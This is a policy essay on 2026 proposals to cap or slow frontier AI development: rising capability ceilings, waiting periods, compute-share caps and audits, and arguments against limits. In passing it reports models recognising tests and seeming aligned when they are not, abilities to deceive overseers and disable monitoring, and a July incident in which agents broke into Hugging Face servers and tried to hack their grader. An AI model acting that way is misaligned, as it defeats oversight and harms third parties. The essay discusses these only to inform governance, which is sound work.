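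Developers would still have to prove that the oversight works, and they may not be able to. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects models to increasingly seem aligned even when they are not, and welcomes outside oversight and international coordination, but believes that more careful pacing will not be enough to limit the long-term risk.

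If that is right, OpenAI's second principle requires evidence that ordinary tests cannot provide. A strict regulator would then refuse to raise the ceiling, and the proposal would work much like MIRI's conditional halt, but starting at a higher level of capability. A lenient regulator would approve models based on tests they had recognised as tests. This is another reason to begin with monitorability. If developers can see that a model suspects it is being tested, they know not to rely on the result. They can check a monitor by training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the monitor detects it, although a monitor that catches planted misbehaviour may still miss the kind that a model develops by itself.

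### More capable than which people?

AI has no single level of ability, so a ceiling "relative to people" is not a single line. Sutskever described a model that does well on very hard tests but, when a user asks it to fix a bug in a program, introduces a second bug. When asked to fix the second, it brings back the first. He compared such models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is superb at it, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

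If the purpose of a ceiling is to keep people in control, it should mainly limit abilities that a system could use to escape control, such as deceiving its overseers, disabling their monitoring or building a more capable successor. Even a narrow lead over people in these areas might be dangerous, while a huge lead in arithmetic or protein chemistry might not affect control at all. A limit on every ability would be absurd because it would rule out pocket calculators, and a limit on average ability would allow a system that was far better than any person at breaking into computers, as long as it was bad enough at other things.

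It also matters whether the people in the comparison have AI to help them. OpenAI has elsewhere written about AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when AI assists them, which suggests that the people in the comparison have that help too. But if they may use the same AI the rule is meant to limit, the rule becomes partly circular. Suppose people who use a new model always reach 80% of its score, and safeguards can handle a gap of 30 points. The model's score, A, must then satisfy A ≤ 0.8A + 30, which puts the ceiling at 150. The ceiling doubles to 300 if better tools bring people to 90% of the model's score, and it disappears if they reach 100%.

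That would make sense if the people were contributing. But the owner in Sutskever's story would also score close to 100%, because the AI does all the work and the owner approves it. A better comparison would be with people who use only models that have already passed the previous threshold. If those models bring people to 120, the next model would be allowed to reach 150, but it could help people only after passing its own safety tests. This version fits the purpose of the ceiling, because these people and models would have to oversee the new model.

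Even so, a model might be below the ceiling at release and above it a year later. Sutskever expects superintelligence to resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. Many copies could learn different jobs and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. A single test before release would miss this later learning, so regulators would have to retest such a system at intervals and perhaps restrict how much it could learn between tests.

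### Is a moving limit a limit?

Downes dismisses the essay as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". If OpenAI can raise the ceiling whenever its models come near it, the ceiling will never limit them.

Some moving limits are ineffective. Congress limits how much the US government may borrow, and has raised or suspended the limit dozens of times, usually as borrowing approached it. Other limits are effective even though they move. A company testing a new drug is allowed to give it to a small group of people first, and to larger groups only if the results justify it. The permitted number rises over time, yet most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The difference is mainly in who decides and on what grounds. Congress approves the spending that makes the borrowing necessary and also votes on the limit, whereas a drug company has to satisfy a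 regulator that is willing to say no.

So Downes is wrong about rising ceilings in general, but he has a strong case against this one as it stands. It has no number, so a developer cannot break it, and nobody has the job of refusing permission. OpenAI could answer him by naming a first threshold, letting an outside body judge the evidence, and accepting in advance that the ceiling might not rise for years. OpenAI's pause in September shows some willingness to accept the drawbacks of stopping, but the company decided for itself when to resume.

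A serious limit would also have to fall when safeguards get worse, for instance if a monitoring method stops working, as the ceiling does in the rule A ≤ H + g. Altman's statement on X, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions only that the limits "can increase over time". Lowering them would be much more disruptive than delaying a new model, because a company might have to withdraw a product that millions of people already used. If the developer had published the model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody could withdraw it. The evidence for passing a threshold would therefore have to account for safeguards failing later, as well as show that they work on the day of the test.

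## The case for slowing development without a ceiling

Supporters of a slower pace want to limit how fast AI improves, wherever development eventually leads, so they can leave aside some of the questions that OpenAI has yet to answer, such as where to put the first threshold. But "slower" is as vague as "limited" until somebody says what has to slow down and by how much. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would involve. Two fairly definite answers have emerged since the summer. One would require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next. The other would limit the share of its computing power that a company may use to make models more capable.

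### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, sets out the general argument in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that developers need to be able to make each new level of capability safe ("safety progress"), judge how dangerous the next step would be ("risk evaluation"), and hold back when safety work has fallen behind ("capability restraint"). Safety work takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith remarks that some people oppose restraint while admitting that humanity might realistically need it to survive, and he says their plan in that case amounts to dying.

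His case is strongest for having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". A government can create that option before anyone agrees on how great the danger is. He has more doubts about how well it would work. Halting all progress ("red-lighting") is simpler than also approving further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"), because judging whether a step is safe may require countries to share secret methods. Restraint could also concentrate power, let authoritarian governments gain ground or provoke a backlash. Research into better methods is harder to monitor than chips, and as methods improve, any computing power that escapes control becomes more useful.

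The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for brakes of this kind. It had 1,134 signatories when it came out, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Their personal comments show how much they disagree despite signing the same text. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow it down together to survive. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but it provides little evidence of how many would use it now.

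### Amodei's reasons

In September Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, asked for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before supports this. Amodei fears that AI-assisted development could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

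His other reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with equally bad goals could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his own and hard to test, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that agents are becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to control them. Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents.

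Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

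In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first two of these points also count against a slower pace, though less heavily. Whether a country slows down or stops, rivals who keep going gain on it and patients wait longer for new treatments. Amodei's case for slowing rather than stopping therefore depends mostly on his belief that people can build AI safely after a modest delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems,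 but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
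- Evaluators from outside would work within each company, with roughly the access of an employee, and check that its safeguards operate as it describes.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people intervening or understanding the process.
- The law would pace the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

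He also wants the government to be able to block releases, training runs and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Internal use matters because a company can use a model for AI research long before selling it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness.

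The fifth principle is close to OpenAI's rising ceiling, since both would hold a model back until its safeguards were good enough. The speed limit differs because it would slow development even when no model had reached a threshold.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. In the meantime, the company's researchers would continue to use older models. The wait would give people time to examine the new model before it writes code for its successor, when it might pass on bad goals. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

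How much this slows research depends on how far the older model is behind the newest. If the time horizon of leading models doubles every four months, a model 60 days behind can handle tasks about 70% as long as the newest model can, which is a handicap but not a severe one. A model 14 days behind can handle tasks 92% as long, and one nine months behind can handle tasks about a fifth as long.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because every new frontier model has to wait. They are still short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only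 slightly behind.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reaches similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would apply only to significantly better models, so the real delay would probably be shorter. The two sets of estimates are not independent, and they agree partly because they rest on the same project's modelling. Still, a delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped for an extra year or two.

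Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Lifland thinks that continuing the policy throughout the period of rapid progress would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He also values it as practice.

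Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its parameters from theft. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety and security work. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), no incident caused the delay, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

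Lifland's model suggests that this postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so a run that starts in January benefits from discoveries made since November. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the build-up of unused methods a "software overhang" and warns that rivals could steal them before training resumes. Transferring 100 people may matter more than the six-week delay, because it both adds to safety research and takes skilled people away from capability research.

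### Limiting the share of compute spent on capability

If delaying a training run does so little, a slowdown has to slow the research done between runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. A cap on the size of a single training run would not restrict most of that work. The AI Futures Project would instead limit the share of its chips that a company may use to make models more capable.

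In August, a week after the employees' letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. They had spent most of a week on the options, which they called tentative. Under their proposal, the government would start with the simplest option and move towards those that are harder to carry out well.

The simplest way to slow development is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. Inspectors would have to make few judgment calls, but companies would have no chips left for their own safety research. This option therefore suits an emergency better than a long slowdown.

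A less drastic rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for transparent safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. "Transparent" means companies publish all code and results from that work, with few exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether a project is really about safety. A company that used its safety allowance to make better models would give its discoveries to competitors, and outsiders could see what it was doing. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the percentages if progress was still too fast. It might use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers pretraining loss as another measure.

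Instead of using those percentages, the government could restrict which models may do AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period works the same way but lasts two to three months.

The last option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the law might require, for example, that the risk of existential catastrophe stay below 1% per month. Companies would then have a reason to use safer methods even if they needed ten times as much compute. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal, but they warn that risk estimates are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them. A company at their example limit of 1% per month would also accumulate a risk of about 11% over a year, and five such companies with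 independent risks would together reach about 45%.

By November the project preferred a cap on research compute to Amodei's thresholds. A cap applies whether or not anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Thresholds slow a company down only when an assessor finds its safeguards inadequate, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid disputes over every decision. But a cap also slows down companies whose work is safe.

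### An example of reallocation

Dean and Larsen (2026) develop the idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In their example, a company reduces the share of its compute used for capabilities work from 66% to 20%. The initial 66% consists of 64% for research and development and 2% for serving customers whose conversations later help train models.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
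| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not add capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps all its chips and can use far more of them to serve paying customers. That makes the plan easier to accept than a cap on total compute, at least for a company with more demand than it can meet.

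If a company's total compute grows, however, its capabilities compute can grow too, even under a limit on its share. Going from 66% to 20% cuts capabilities compute to less than a third of its old level. If the company doubled its total compute every year, capabilities compute would return to that level after about 21 months. It would still be well below what it would have been without the limit, but a government that wanted a steady slowdown might have to keep lowering the percentage.

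In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, roughly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. The estimate is rough and assumes a stricter cap than the one in the example, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

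Extra compute for safety research may not have to come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can take it from capabilities research or from customers. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance is 25% at full speed, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

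The regulator in Gan's model also limits how long any capability can be delayed, while the AI Futures Project's plan aims for a long delay. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the project's proposal to give customers more compute than it seems. It is more relevant to a government that has ruled out a long slowdown, because it suggests that spending more on safety could still help a great deal.

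### Counting the compute

Companies have an obvious reason to understate their capabilities work, so Dean and Larsen want audited reports. They call them verified compute allocation disclosures.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran the job. For research jobs the log also includes the code and data, along with links to any AI agents that the job started. When a model serves customers, the log records the number of tokens and whether the conversations feed into training. It also keeps transcripts, except where a customer has an agreement that the company will not retain its data.
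2. People and AI systems classify each job as capabilities work or not. The company also estimates how much of its capacity was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.
3. The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose customers get 80,000 hours on old chips and researchers get 20,000 hours on new ones that are four times as fast. Research takes 20% of the hours but half of the computing power.
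4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It adds its conversion rates, an estimate of its error, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work.

An independent auditor then verifies the report. The company picks the 30 projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses. A large disguised project would therefore be hard to keep out of the reports, though someone would still have to recognise it from its description. A project that used 10% of the supposedly harmless compute would have a 96% chance of appearing in a given report. One that used 1% would have a 26% chance, but would almost certainly appear at least once in half a year of reports.

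Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are capabilities research on chips outside the company and falsely labeled research. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even against such a company. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, almost a third more than it admitted.

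Lifland argues that nearly every other form of pacing needs the same audits. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would have to confirm that no internal job used the new model, and that the company was not evading the rule by doing research with the public version or a competitor's model. Inspectors would need to know about every chip the company can use, which leads to the larger problem of tracking chips.

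Some companies may be willing to start reporting on their AI development before a law requires it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee their agents. The company included a first set of its own figures and plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them.

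### What counts as capabilities work

Counting chips is easier than determining what they are used for. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes compute used to experiment on algorithms, prepare data, train stronger models, and run models internally to help with any of these tasks.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose two tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. The simplest definition that passes both tests covers everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield start with this definition but exempt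 giving outsiders access to models, narrow safety work and narrow product development. If those exemptions caused too many disputes, they would drop the ones for safety work, product development or both.

They do not claim to identify which activities really improve capabilities, because they think the boundary is too fuzzy. They would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI, and they largely ignore work that uses little compute.

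The boundary between safety and capabilities research is fuzzy because the same discovery often serves both purposes. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted. A tool that shows why a model fails can help a developer correct the model's goals or improve its scores. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, both projects would count against the capabilities allowance. This prevents companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, but it also discourages some of the safety research that a slowdown is supposed to make time for. The exemption for small projects is also a risk, because an idea that needs few chips can make every later training run more efficient.

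### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks AI companies should not set their own pace. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also thinks that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way.

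Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the industry's funders paid them as much as Anthropic's own staff, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much, the good ones would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that approved its misleading accounts.

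This objection to voluntary pacing is convincing, but it has less force against the law Amodei outlined two months later, which would require evaluators in every frontier company and let the government block dangerous models. Lifland supports the power to block models despite his doubts about risk assessment, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. Dean and Larsen would also attach legal consequences to false reports about compute, for instance by having companies include their compute reports in financial disclosures.

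But a law alone would not settle Karpf's question about pay, and until a law exists, Anthropic sets its own pace. It has chosen to wait 14 days while recommending at least 60 for the whole industry. The likely reason for its shorter wait is the competitive pressure that the employees' letter described.

### Does a slower pace only delay the danger?

Supporters of a ban object that a slower pace still leads to superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that Amodei in effect offers to slow down to 85, when the only safe thing is to stop. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, so six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. Even that is generous, because he assumes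 no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock, who let research continue, found a delay of 37 days.

Amodei thinks the danger of a given level of capability depends on how carefully people build the system, and that safety research can therefore reduce it. The comparison with a canyon instead assumes that the edge stays where it is, so slowing down only changes when the car goes over. If Amodei is right, a delay helps when it lasts long enough for safeguards to be ready by the time the capability that needs them arrives. Suppose that capability is two years away at the present pace and the safeguards are three years away. A one-year delay would prevent a disaster, but a four-month delay would not. If the safeguards were ten years away, neither would be enough.

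The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take, and nobody has good evidence on that. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated an international agreement. But Amodei's specific proposals are unlikely to provide the one or two years he has in mind. The 60-day wait would have to be several times longer to gain even one year, unless the agency in charge also used its power to block models for long periods.

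The 15% cap comes closer, but Larsen and Dean call the year it might gain "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy, and one of the two they suggest is MIRI's international halt. Amodei wants to slow down so that companies can keep building more capable AI safely. He and the AI Futures Project could support much of the same law in 2027 and still disagree about what should follow it.

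## The case against limiting AI capability

Limits on AI would postpone its benefits. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, each year of delay would mean millions of preventable deaths, and some opponents of limits think this outweighs even a large risk of catastrophe. Others fear the powers that governments would need to enforce a limit. A third group, mostly academics, thinks that harm depends mainly on how people use AI and how well society has prepared, so a limit on capability would not address the main causes.

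### Weighing lives against delay

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book persuaded many people that superintelligence could be dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want it to arrive if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that refusing to play is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation.

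In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases expected remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

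This holds for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the 1,400 in the calculation becomes 60, and the highest tolerable risk drops to 33%.

Safety research can continue during a delay, but about 170,000 people die each day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay saves present lives on balance only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save an expected 82 million lives, more than the 62 million lost during the delay, but cutting it to 9.5% would save only 41 million. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimated for Amodei's waiting period would have to cut the risk by about 0.26 points.

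Bostrom's timing model makes a similar comparison, but in years of life. Let p be the present chance of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the amount of risk that a year of safety work removes. The right side is the share of people who die during that year but whom a successful launch would have saved, minus a small allowance for the year of ordinary life that everyone else gets while waiting.

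The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best time to wait before launch for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best launch date comes when the risk is still about 19%. The best wait is longest when the risk starts very high and safety research reduces it slowly, because fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and waiting gains little if research achieves nothing.

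Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In many versions of his model, the best strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to move quickly until such a system exists, then pause for months or a few years before putting it to full use.

One of Bostrom's assumptions exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he uses a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The real rate is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are too young to be likely to die soon. Using the real rate in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. That estimate is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be several years.

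### Smaller benefits and future generations

Even a successful superintelligence might not prevent most deaths straight away. New treatments must go through trials, and hospitals must then obtain them and learn to use them. If superintelligence would have prevented only one in five deaths during a one-year delay, the delay would have to cut the risk by just 0.15 percentage points.

Counting years of life instead of deaths also strengthens the case for waiting, unless people can expect to live for centuries. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill people of all ages. Suppose superintelligence gave each person it saved ten more years. A year's delay would cost 620 million years of life, while extinction would destroy about 328 billion, or 40 years for each of 8.2 billion people. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by at least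 0.19 percentage points. Bostrom's tolerance for high risks therefore depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would reverse ageing.

Counting future generations changes the answer even more, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. If 100 billion future people count as much as those alive now, the required cut falls from 0.75 points to 0.06. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers which timing is best for humanity's long-run survival. Delay is harmful here too, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy civilisation in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than these other dangers add.

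If the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and the AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is around 1%. Bostrom's model gave a wait of eight months for people who care only about their own lives. Still, concern for future generations does not require waiting until the risk is zero. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

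Olle Häggström, who criticised Amodei's slowdown as too timid, is more hostile to Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that it leaves out future generations, most of what people actually want, and their consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

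Averaging over lives creates a related problem. The simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people so that the others can live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second option, even if they expected to survive.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he left the interests of future generations for later work. He adds that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. So Häggström's majority could vote for a delay that many old, ill or poor people would not survive. This is a real drawback of requiring consent, but it does not give the minority a right to endanger everyone else.

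The delay argument is a good argument against a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits of superintelligence even if it became safe. It is much weaker against a slowdown of a year or two. If the risk is 10% and two more years of research would remove a quarter of it, waiting would reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points, while the loss from the delay would be at most 1.5 points.

### Who would hold the power?

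Someone has to enforce a limit. If companies need a licence to train the most capable models, officials decide who gets one, and licensed companies have an advantage over everyone else. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, fear that the government's powers would keep growing. They point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability scarce would therefore have to restrict downloadable models as well, and might then restrict paid access to closed ones and the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

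Kapoor and Narayanan also give examples of governments going too far. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a recent warning.

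Bostrom adds that the control apparatus needed to enforce a pause could move the world toward totalitarianism. A pause that exempted national security might be especially dangerous because it would shift AI work from companies to the armed forces, where the public sees less of it, and could make an AI-assisted coup easier. Carlsmith worries most about international agreements, many of which would tend to centralise AI development.

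Leaving AI unlimited would not spread power evenly either. Only a few companies can afford 100,000 chips for a training run, and if one of them automated AI research first, its lead might grow quickly. The objection is therefore more useful for choosing between limits than for rejecting all of them. Licences let officials choose whom to favour, while a cap on everyone, including the armed forces, leaves them much less choice. Inspectors would still have to find out where the chips are and how they are being used.

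Kapoor and Narayanan offer three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification: it acts on harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. Most limits on capability show the first two. A limit that Congress passed and courts could review would avoid the third, but one imposed by emergency order would not.

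Amodei (2026) accepts some of these worries in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that governments have grave powers and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He says laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic mostly limited itself to supporting transparency rules, chip export controls and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which could order tests of the most capable AI models and block or reverse their release.

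Amodei's comparison with aviation answers the worry about incompetence better than the worry about abuse. Millions of people ask AI models about politics, so a government would have more reason to block a model for its political answers than to ground a plane. The agency would therefore need narrow, published criteria and independent courts to enforce them.

### Opponents in government and industry

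Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The White House said the order's requirements were burdensome and would stifle innovation. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, people should consider whether they would mainly benefit that company. Karpf later raised the same suspicion about Anthropic.

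The administration has since shifted its position slightly. Amodei welcomed a June 2026 executive order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government, though Anthropic wanted more. The administration's other main reason for resisting limits is fear of losing ground to China, and the strength of that reason depends on whether rivals would also keep to a limit.

In industry, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made the argument about delay most bluntly. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His argument leaves out the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill. Mark Zuckerberg argues for giving everyone their own superintelligence, mostly because he would rather spread power among billions of people than leave it with a few institutions.

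Some opponents of limits have no commercial interest in AI. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, many scholars thought the government was exceeding its authority because only people who already feared AI would accept its reasons. They held that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But companies that build superintelligence also impose a risk on people who reasonably reject it, so the principle does not settle which side should give way.

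### Is intelligence the wrong target?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but argue that this need not end in a loss of control, because a capable system can do great harm only if it also has power, meaning the ability to change the world around it.

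People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. AI adds to those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and they expect it to far outperform such people at relatively few real tasks. For instance, they predict that it will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

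On this view, developers and regulators should limit what a system can reach and what it can do without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it while it works, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. A company could apply all these measures to a very capable model.

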